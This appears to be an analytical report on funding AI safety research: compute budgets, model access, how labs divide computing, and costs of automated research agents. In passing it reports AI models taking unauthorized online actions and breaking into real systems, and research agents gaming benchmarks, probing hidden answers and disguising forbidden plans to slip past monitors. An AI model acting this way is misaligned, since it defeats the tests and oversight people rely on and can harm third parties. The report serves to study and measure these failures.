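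Larger token budgets can reveal abilities that smaller ones miss. When AISI raised the limit on its cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated length of task that the best models complete 80 percent of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14. No model completed one simulated attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

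The gain from extra tokens depends on the subject. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores on software tasks by about 25 percent, but on a set of health questions every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Many safety evaluations test whether a model behaves honestly or follows its developer's intentions. A model can't check this in the same way, so the cybersecurity results may overstate what longer attempts would reveal in those evaluations.

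Many evaluators probably spend too little per attempt. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* notes that an agent's attempt at one of a set of machine-learning challenges costs at most a few dollars, while a person would take hours and cost hundreds of dollars in labor. Evaluators can save some money by dropping tasks that almost every agent solves or almost none does. According to Hugging Face, this makes agent evaluations 2 to 3.5 times cheaper and ranks the models in nearly the same order. Dropping these tasks wouldn't help anyone estimate how often a model does something dangerous, because they may be the ones where it does.

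### Computing budgets per researcher

Published computing budgets at fellowships for new safety researchers have grown quickly. MATS, a nonprofit that pairs fellows with experienced researchers, will allow technical fellows up to $16,000 a month for computing in early 2027, about four times the monthly rate in summer 2026, when it offered $12,000 for the full 12 weeks. Constellation's Astra Fellowship provides about $15,000 a month to fellows who do experiments, close to what Anthropic offers. OpenAI's safety fellowship also includes computing.

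| Fellowship | Computing per month | Stipend per month | Computing as a share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | about $4,300 | about $5,400 | 44% |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | $8,000 | $5,000 | 62% |
| MATS, winter 2027, technical | up to $16,000 | $6,400 | up to 71% |
| MATS, winter 2027, non-technical | up to $8,000 | $6,400 | up to 56% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | about $15,000 | about $16,700 | 47% |
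| Constellation, experimental research | about $15,000 | $8,400 | 64% |

These shares are higher than the programs' true capital shares because they leave out housing, offices and the pay of mentors and managers, and because some fellows won't spend their whole computing budget. A stipend is also well below the full cost of an experienced researcher. If that researcher costs $250,000 a year, $16,000 a month of computing would be about 43 percent of the combined cost, which is still close to the 50 percent capital share of the hypothetical field.

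MATS raised these budgets while describing work on AI risk as one of the most talent-constrained problems in the world. This is consistent if good applicants are scarce and each one accepted can use more chips. A fellowship can also raise a computing limit in a few weeks, while experienced mentors take years to train.

### Cash, clusters, credits and gifts in kind

Cash is the most flexible way to fund computing, because a researcher can switch to a cheaper supplier or hire an assistant instead. Some funders give both cash and computing. The Alignment Project, a £15 million fund backed by the British government, companies and foundations, opened in July 2025 and typically offers £50,000 to £1 million per project. Grantees also get computing from Amazon Web Services, one of the backers. Foresight Institute's AI for Science & Safety Nodes programme typically gives grants of $30,000 to $100,000,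 along with computing and desks in San Francisco or Berlin. It asks applicants to automate work with computing instead of budgeting for large teams, and it strongly prefers people who will work at one of the two sites.

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $1,443,540 over three years for Hofvarpnir Studios to build and maintain a shared computing cluster, according to Longterm Wiki's *Hofvarpnir Studios — Compute Cluster for AI Safety Research*. The cluster was for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and for researchers at the university's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. The same sum would rent about 22 H100s continuously for three years at $2.50 an hour each.

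Credits pay for only one company's service. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models, to people who study the safety of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Credits suit researchers who would have chosen the service anyway, but are worth less than their face value to anyone who could have done the same work more cheaply elsewhere.

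Nvidia has promised $250 million worth of computing to British AI safety research. Dina (2026) reports in *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research* that British cloud companies that use Nvidia's chips will supply it, at $50 million a year. Most of it is for the wider British safety community, and a portion is for groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. When Nvidia announced the gift in October 2026, it had not yet chosen the suppliers or agreed commercial terms with them. Nvidia valued the gift itself, so the amount of computing researchers will receive is uncertain.

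If the gift is worth what Nvidia says, $50 million a year could give about 260 researchers the $16,000 a month of computing power that MATS allows its technical fellows. Only an estimated 600 people worldwide did technical AI safety work in 2025. Employing 260 researchers at $250,000 each would cost another $65 million a year, which the gift doesn't cover. British funders will therefore need to pay for many more people, or the existing researchers will have to find good uses for much larger experiments.

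The gift also promotes Nvidia's products. As Dina points out, the company is paying for access to its own chips, which its partners sell. The planned research on secure agents will also use Nvidia's software. These products may be good for the research, but a British laboratory with $50 million in cash might have bought something else.

### Owning or renting chips

Whether a funder should buy chips or pay rent depends mostly on how many hours the chips will be busy. Owning costs less if the share of hours in use is above

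(P + m × T) / (8,760 × r × T)

P is the purchase price of a chip and its share of the server and network, minus resale value. m is the yearly running cost, T is the number of years in service, r is the hourly rent, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At $2.50 an hour, renting a chip continuously for three years costs $65,700. If a chip costs $35,000 after resale and $5,000 a year to run, owning it for three years costs $50,000. Owning then saves money if the chip is busy more than 76 percent of the time.

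If the rent dropped to $1.50 an hour per chip just after the laboratory bought its chips, renting for three years would cost at most $39,420 per chip, and owning would cost more even with the chips in constant use. A single research group may find it hard to keep its chips busy 76 percent of the time, since it uses many before a deadline and few while it writes up results. Several groups with different deadlines can keep a shared cluster busier.

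Small clusters also spread the cost of staff over fewer chips. An engineer who costs $250,000 a year adds about $11,400 a year to the cost of each chip in a cluster of 22, but only $500 in a cluster of 500. With that added, the chips in the small cluster would cost more than rented ones even if they ran constantly. A laboratory should usually rent unless it already has someone to look after the machines. Owning may still be worthwhile for work on dangerous models or data that researchers don't want to put on someone else's computers.

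### Results per computing dollar

*At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut* asks what discovery in AI safety is worth $50,000 of computing, and says that even $5,000 or $10,000 begins to compete with saving a life through a well-chosen global health charity. When someone points out that salaries cost more, the poster replies that some projects spend more than a high yearly salary on computing within a month, or even days, and that organizations think harder about whom to hire than about which experiments to run.

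When a fellow's monthly computing budget is more than twice the stipend, a wasteful experiment can cost more than a wasted month of the fellow's time, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny. A program could ask fellows to predict the result of each large experiment and say what they would do differently if the prediction were wrong. This takes an hour or two and would catch many of the unnecessary runs.

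More than 200 people have joined Anthropic's fellowship since early 2025, and over 65 percent have published work from it. At the current computing budget of $60,000 per fellow, that is at most about $92,000 for each fellow who published. The computing cost per paper may be different, since several fellows may share one, and the number of papers is weak evidence of how much safer AI has become. It is also unclear how much the computing contributed, because no comparable group of fellows worked with half the budget. Randomly varying fellows' budgets, as Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to do, would provide that comparison.

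Evaluations allow a more direct measure, the cost per success. Irregular, a company that works with AISI on cybersecurity tests, calculates it by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. According to AISI, the cost per success falls at first as the token limit rises, because very short attempts rarely succeed, then rises once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. Evaluators can plot this curve for a few tasks and set the limit near its lowest point, although they may need a higher limit when looking for the most dangerous thing a model can do.

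AISI found that, across its tasks, the success rate rises by about the same amount each time the token limit doubles, so at ten times the limit each additional token adds a tenth as much. Even so, raising the limit could change a judgment about whether a model is safe to release. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million.

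Other results suggest that a lot of computing power is used without benefit. Hugging Face reports a comparison in which one agent completed 40 percent of a set of web tasks at a cost of $1,577, while another completed 42 percent for $171. Kapoor and colleagues found that telling models to reason for longer lowered accuracy in most cases. Some tests were also faulty. An agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks in the original version of one customer-service test. Running such a test many times would make the result more precise without correcting it, but a researcher might have found the fault by spending an afternoon reading the logs.

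These comparisons measure how well agents perform per dollar, not how much researchers learn. Researchers still learn something from an evaluation that shows an expensive agent doing no better than a cheap one. Overall, the evidence supports paying for long attempts at well-made tasks and for searches for rare, dangerous behavior. It gives much less support to raising every researcher's computing budget by the same amount.

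### Safety work that needs few chips

Some safety research would gain little from a larger cluster. *The Alignment Project* invites proposals from learning theory (the mathematical study of what a system can learn from data), information theory and the cognitive sciences. A theorist trying to prove that a training method cannot reward deception needs time and good colleagues, and perhaps some tokens for an AI system that helps look for proofs. Donors who share the forum commenter's doubts about experiments would probably prefer this work, but they would have to fund more researchers, and few people can do it.

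Researchers can also study experiments that someone else has paid for. Kapoor and colleagues released the logs of all their agents, about 2.5 billion tokens, so others can look for strange or harmful behavior without spending another $40,000. Hugging Face urges evaluators to share detailed results in a common format, because laboratories, academics and auditors often pay separately to run the same tests. But people still have to read the logs, and one person reading 250 words a minute would take about 60 working years to finish those from Kapoor and colleagues.

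## Access to models and computing inside AI companies

A donor can rent a thousand chips for a safety researcher, but the researcher also needs a model to run on them. AI companies keep their strongest models on their own servers and decide what outsiders may do with them. Model access is the permission and technical means to query, retrain or look inside a model. Companies sell some forms of access, but the rest depend on their agreement, which a larger grant may not secure.

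### From paid queries to full weights

The simplest kind of access is a paid query, in which the researcher sends text to the company's servers and the model replies. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Queries are enough to measure how often a model lies to a user or cheats on a coding task, but they don't reveal why. The researcher also can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter the company added.

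Some companies also sell retraining, in which they use their own computers to train a model further on the customer's examples and then let the customer query it. Testing whether safeguards survive further training requires at least this much access, which Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker offers for open-weight models. A company that retrains its own closed model may screen the customer's examples first, so if a safeguard survives, the screening may be the reason.

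Evaluators need a version of a model without the standard safeguards to find the most dangerous thing it can do. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 in this form, with internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes three incidents in which Claude models without cybersecurity safeguards broke into real computer systems, after a mistake in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. Companies therefore have good reason to share such versions sparingly. A donor can pay for a secure test environment and the staff to run it, which may make a company more willing to share them.

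Interpretability researchers need access to a model's internal activity, for instance to test whether the model represents the true answer when it gives a false one. A company could allow this by running the researcher's code on its own machines, without handing over the weights (the model's parameters). A researcher who has the weights can do everything described so far without asking permission, and can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model.

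| Access | A company's closed model | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid queries | For sale | For sale, or run on rented chips |
| Retraining | For sale for some models | For sale, or run on rented chips |
| No standard safeguards | Only by agreement | Researchers can try to remove them by retraining |
| Internal activity | Only by agreement | Costs only chips and storage |
| Full weights | Rarely available to outsiders | Free to download |

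Free weights can still be expensive to use. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*), which take up 3 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 38 chips, which in practice means five servers with eight chips each. At $2.50 an hour per chip, those 40 chips cost $100 an hour, so a fellow with $16,000 a month for computing could run the model for 160 hours a month. Retraining every parameter by the usual method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, which requires 600 chips and costs $1,500 an hour in total. Researchers can avoid most of that cost by training a small set of added parameters instead.

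A shared service can load such a model once and run many groups' experiments on it. Running forty chips all year would cost $876,000, about as much as three or four researchers. Split among 20 groups, that is $43,800 each. The Hofvarpnir grant could pay to rent 22 H100s, too few to hold this model.

### How far open-weight models can replace closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones, using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It counts each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best closed model, Claude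 Fable 5.2, scored 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which matters to laboratories that can't use Chinese models.

Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on tests with private questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

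For much safety research, even a ten-month lag behind the best closed models hardly matters. A study of how training teaches a model to deceive can take that long, so even a researcher who started with the best closed model would publish results about an old one. The lag matters more for studying behavior that appears only in the newest models, or for results that a company needs before deciding on a release.

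An open-weight model can also be less capable than what its developer could build. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that Moonshot measured Kimi's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. Tests of the public version will therefore underestimate the hacking ability that Moonshot's training can produce. Researchers can still use the public weights to test how much retraining would restore that ability. But most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data, so researchers usually can't trace a behavior to the examples that caused it.

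### Research that has to happen inside companies

Some safety questions concern one company's models and how it uses them. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Another monitor, which checks finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff review about 50 of them. To estimate how many harmful actions both monitors missed, someone has to read a sample of the work they passed. That work is in Anthropic's logs, and outside researchers could not reproduce it by renting computing power.

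Companies also base safety judgments on internal evidence. In early 2026 Anthropic concluded there was a very low risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or the company's weaker models would automate research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, because the models had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, could examine that reasoning only because Anthropic shared its evidence.

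According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that depends on frontier models and large amounts of computing, but companies have no lasting advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI announced in the same post that it was giving $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which now has more than £27 million. The project offers grantees money and computing, but neither is a substitute for access to an unreleased model.

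AI companies plan to give a few outsiders more access. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised model access to the new British laboratory for AI and biosecurity. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to place evaluators from several outside organizations in the company and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. The evaluators will check safety practices and report incidents. A donor could pay their salaries, but Anthropic decides whether to let them in.

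Anthropic's bug bounty program is open to many more people. It pays anyone who finds a worrying way around the safeguards against misuse, and hundreds have taken part. The company also built an automated system to attack its biological weapons filters, meant to find as much as all those participants combined. It reached that goal in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). Computing could replace a great deal of human effort here, but Anthropic owned the filters and chose to let an automated system attack them.

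### How companies divide their computing

AI companies have the largest stock of computing that could be used for safety research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, based on the power capacity of its data centers. Renting that many at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $100 million a day. All the philanthropic money expected for AI safety in 2026, $1.85 billion, would pay for 18 days.

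AI companies use their chips to serve customers, to make models more capable and to make them safer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used an estimated 6 percent of the company's research and development computing in the week of July 13 to 20. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of its total computing spending in the first half of 2026, down from at most 38 percent in 2025. If research and development took about 70 percent of the total, safety's share of the total was roughly 4 percent.

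That figure doesn't measure total effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model does. A team of 50 people who design experiments and read transcripts could do valuable work with a tiny share of the company's chips.

A grant to a nonprofit doesn't change how the company divides its computing, because the nonprofit either rents its own chips or buys queries like any other customer. If a donor paid a company to do more safety research, the company could reduce its own spending on that research by the same amount. In a passage that Gan quotes, Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool", and it typically commits to buying capacity years in advance. Even buying shares would give a donor little influence. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company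 owned by the founders would hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake would generally choose a majority of the directors.

A company's promise may not guarantee that safety researchers get computing either. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a new team, Superalignment, and pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing it had secured by then, over four years, to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing. OpenAI later wrote that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company and that it was still keeping the pledge. Critics replied that the original announcement had plainly connected the computing to the new team.

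The pledged computing would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total. If OpenAI's computing doubled every year, a fifth of its 2023 stock would be 1.25 percent of the total by 2027, even if safety researchers could use that entire fifth continuously.

### Taking safety computing from customers or from capability research

Governments could require companies to divide their computing power differently. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as one option, minimum shares of 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for transparent safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for making models more capable. Gan asks where extra computing for safety should come from if a regulator can set one company's shares.

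Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate coding. If nothing slows it down, it ends 18 months later, when AI outperforms the best human experts. The company's computing doubles every six months, with 50 percent going to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. The risk in any month of permanently losing control of AI is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly risk from using models at their current level of capability, v is the speed at which capability rises, k is the risk from each unit of that rise, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If H is the sum of the monthly risks, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). For the scenario, Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from the AI Futures Project, and also tries 25 percent. Slowing capability research adds months of exposure to h, but it gives safety knowledge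 more time to grow before models reach each new level.

In the baseline, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. If that share is s percent, the speed of learning, compared with the start, is

½ + ½√(s/5)

The value of services also grows with the square root of the customers' share, so if that share falls from 45 percent to i percent, customers lose a fraction 1 − √(i/45) of the value. If the regulator lets them lose 11.5 percent of it, their share can fall to 35.2 percent and safety's share can rise to 14.8 percent. Nearly tripling safety's share speeds up learning by only 36 percent, but it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 58 percent.

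The same sacrifice lowers the probability to 51 percent if the company does more of the safety work early. Customers lose less because the company has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage, and the knowledge protects against more of the later risk. If the probability starts at 25 percent, doing more of the work early lowers it to 14 percent. The table gives the best plans Gan found, with shares that change over time. It measures customers' loss relative to the services they would have received during the 18 months.

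| Services customers may lose | Only customers give up computing | Capability research may also give it up, and customers can later use its chips | Capability research may also give it up, but customers can't use its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

In the baseline, a chip taken from capability research reduces risk by 25 percent more than one taken from customers, because the slowdown gives safety work more time. But each percentage point taken from capability research postpones the end of the period by 0.11 months, so customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research no longer needs. With the smallest sacrifice in the table, it is better to take computing only from customers if they could eventually use more than 63.5 percent of the company's chips. If they could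 use less, some should come from capability research too. With a larger sacrifice, more should come from capability research, because customers value each remaining chip more as their share shrinks.

The answer also depends on how computing is split at the start. If capability research begins with more than 64 percent, it should contribute regardless of how many chips customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it does begin above that level, since at least 73 percent of computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. But that figure includes free users and other internal use, so the share for capability research alone could be below 64 percent.

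Gan chose the square root for customer services without measuring it, and the answer depends on that choice. If extra services lose value faster, with an exponent of one quarter, some of the extra computing should come from capability research in every case. With an exponent of three quarters, all of it should come from customers, even if they could never use the freed chips. The 75 percent figure affects the size of the risks but not which source is cheaper.

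The model also leaves out researchers, so safety learning in it speeds up by 36 percent even if no one is free to design the extra experiments. If computing and safety staff are strong complements, a company that tripled its safety computing without hiring would learn less than Gan assumes, unless AI agents did much of the additional work. The results are therefore better evidence about where the computing should come from than about how much it would improve safety.

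### Disclosing how companies use their chips

A rule that sets the shares of computing for safety and capability research needs a way to check them. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls computing "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. An auditor can count chips and hours, but telling safety research from capability research is harder because the same experiment can serve both. In Gan's model, the probability of catastrophe can be 5.9 percentage points higher when a regulator fixes the shares without knowing whether safety work also advances capability than when the regulator knows.

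In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log every computing job with its chip-hours, its owner and details such as the model or data it used. Companies would convert chip-hours on different chips to a common unit, then use AI systems and people to classify each job. Any work that made models more capable would count as capability research, even if it also made them safer. Companies would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

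In their example of a company without limits, capability research takes 66 percent of computing, including 2 percent that serves customers but also feeds into training. Serving customers takes another 19 percent, filters against misuse 4 percent, and research that doesn't advance capability 4 percent, while 7 percent sits idle. With limits, capability research falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent. Some safety researchers would lose out under this definition, because a team whose method makes models both more honest and more useful would have to compete for part of the 20 percent.

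Dean and Larsen don't think the basic procedure is reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel capability work or run it on someone else's chips. They argue that further checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all computing, the error could exceed the 4 percent used for research that doesn't advance capability. The method could then confirm a fall in capability research from 66 to 20 percent, but it couldn't reliably show whether safety research had grown from 4 to 6 percent.

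Checking the disclosures would also take people. Each disclosure would describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the company had classified as not advancing capability, or 780 a year if it published every two weeks. If an auditor spent a day on each project, every company would need three or four auditors for this task alone. They would have to know enough about AI research to recognize a capability project labeled as safety work, so they would come mostly from the people safety organizations are trying to hire.

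## Paying for AI agents that do research

Donors may be able to get around part of the shortage of safety researchers by paying for research agents, which are AI systems that propose, run and analyze experiments with little human direction.

An agent uses computing in two ways. It processes tokens as it reads papers, chooses an experiment, writes the code and interprets the result, work a researcher would otherwise do. It also needs chips to run the experiment. A budget counts both as capital, but in the production function the tokens add to labor. If agents work well enough, a field that cannot hire more researchers can still add labor by buying tokens.

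### One loop of a research agent

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describe agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that retrain small models to behave better. One of their targets was deception in Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model with about 2 billion parameters. Asked plainly, Gemma names Canberra as the capital of Australia, but it may go along with Sydney if the prompt includes a document that makes that claim. Five agents work on such a problem in parallel, and each repeats this loop for up to 48 hours:

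1. The agent reads a survey of published methods, a leaderboard of what the team has tried and its own notes. It searches the web, ranks a few ideas and picks one.
2. It writes the training program and a short paper that explains the method. The system locks the paper before training starts, so the agent can't rewrite the explanation to fit the result.
3. One AI monitor checks that the program uses no test data and copies no answers from a stronger model. Another checks that the paper describes the program accurately.
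4. The program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, a chip similar to the H100 but with more memory.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and rejects it if its general abilities have clearly dropped.
6. The agent posts the score and the code for the others, updates its notes and starts again.

The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the training closed. The evaluator combines these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method scores zero overall if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved.

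The winning method against deception used pairs of prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. Gemma learned to accept the true statement and correct the false one, rather than contradict every statement.

### Results on problems with a clear score

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, reports an earlier experiment on how well a weak model can teach a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people who will have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The measure is the performance gap recovered:

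(student taught by the weak model − weak model) / (student taught with correct answers − weak model)

If the weak model scores 60 and the student would score 80 after learning from correct answers, the gap is 20 points. A student that scores 75 after learning from the weak model has recovered 15 of those points, or 0.75 of the gap.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours over five days and recovered 97 percent, for about $18,000. At $150 an hour, the rate in the later study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800. The agents did much better, but their labor and computing together cost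 about as much as the two researchers' time.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They could submit answers for scoring without limit, which let them fit their methods to the test, and they could invent new methods while the researchers tuned old ones. The agents' best method also recovered 94 percent of the gap on math problems and 47 percent on coding problems, though the agents had not worked on either. Their second-best method recovered 75 percent on math but made the coding results worse.

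Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. The model's score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they scored the model's preferences too crudely, and they tried only one idea, so this is weak evidence that such methods fail on large models. But it does show that a nearly perfect score on a small model may be of little use to a company.

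Chen and colleagues' study, released in August, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap to a perfect score. For all ten, the best method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and, in nearly all cases, to tests with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations meant to provoke bad behavior.

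For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap across several runs, according to Anthropic, while the six human proposals averaged 20 percent. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, though a researcher with a chip and a few days might have fixed this.

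Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Both groups read the same published research, so people had still supplied many of the ideas. But a donor wouldn't have gained much by paying for 30 new ideas.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 percent of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8. The agent was optimizing for the same kind of Petri audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten failures, so the result doesn't mean that 60 hours of agent time can replace a company's alignment training.

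### People still have to design the tests

Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in alignment research to move from proposing and carrying out ideas to designing evaluations. Their agents found several ways to score well without solving the problem. In the coding task, which was to judge whether a program was correct, some agents ran the program. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks.

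Chen and colleagues hid the test questions and added monitors, but still found cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved disguising a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Some agents did more than one of these things. None of the attempts became a reported result. However, the AI model that found them relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might miss an agent that left its intentions out.

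Even honest agents can produce misleading results if the tests are too narrow. Three teams of agents each worked on a single benchmark for disguised harmful requests. Each team raised its score, but on three other benchmarks the winning methods did no better on average than the untrained model.

The check on general abilities was also weak. The full report shows that scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, although Anthropic's summary says the fixes didn't degrade the models' capabilities. The methods passed because the check reliably catches only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. A larger test would have caught smaller losses, and would have used more chip time but no more agent labor.

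### What an hour of agent time costs

The April experiment cost about $22 per agent-hour, including both tokens and chips. Chen and colleagues give a figure of roughly $4 an hour, which they compare with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers. The $4 covers the model's tokens but not the chip that trains each new model.

At the H100 rent of $2.50 an hour, an agent with its own chip would cost $6.50 an hour, which is still less than the April agents cost. Those agents probably used more chips or more tokens per hour, but Wen and colleagues give only the total.

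Chips alone could explain a difference of that size. In two larger runs in the August study, on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters, each agent had eight H100s. Renting all eight would cost $20 an hour, and tokens would add $4, for a total of $24 per agent-hour. A week with 12 agents would cost about $48,000, not including scoring. Comparing $4 with $150 is therefore a reasonable guide to the price of labor but not of research, since a human researcher would need the chips too.

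### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

A cheap AI agent is a poor bargain if it wastes expensive chips on badly chosen experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments by giving 20 models and 24 human experts the same eight AI research tasks, with one H100 for up to 40 hours. Each model or expert designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments.

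One measure of an AI research agent is the chip time that the best human expert on each task needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, averaged 2.3, with a 95 percent range of 1.15 to 4.37, so it typically needed less than half as much chip time as the expert. This ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of the final results, regardless of chip time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

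An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including chips, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was pay at $119 an hour. The chips cost at most $100 in either case. Using the agent instead of an expert changed the budget from nearly all labor to all capital, although the experiments used no more chips. A field's capital share can therefore rise quickly even if its experiments stay the same size.

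These tasks had a quick, reliable score, which many safety questions lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, an older model's ratio fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, that drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had seen their scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model look for new ideas in 540 final submissions by models. It found no component in them that was absent from published work, but the experts' submissions had none either.

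TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time, while other people agreed with them an estimated 77 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

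Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor judgment by trying very many ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the research that people in the same areas went on to publish. The agents often found the same problems but less often the same concrete approaches, and groups up to 17 times larger leveled off well below the human level. However, matching human research doesn't make a proposal right, and some of the unmatched proposals might have worked. Trying many ideas is most likely to help where an automatic test can discard the bad ones cheaply.

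### How many reviewers the money needs

At $22 an hour, $10 million buys about 455,000 agent-hours. Suppose every 20 of those hours need one hour of human review, which includes designing tests, reading results and looking for cheating. That takes about 22,700 hours a year, or 13 full-time reviewers who each work 1,750 hours. In general, the number of reviewers is

budget / (price of an agent-hour × agent-hours per hour of review × 1,750)

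The last column of the table shows the most AI safety could spend on agents in a year if the field's estimated 600 technical staff each gave a fifth of their time to review. A reviewer costs $250,000 a year.

| Agent-hours per hour of review | Reviewers needed for $10 million of agents | Cost of those reviewers | Most the field could spend on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52 | $13 million | $23 million |
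| 20 | 13 | $3.2 million | $92 million |
| 100 | 2.6 | $650,000 | $460 million |
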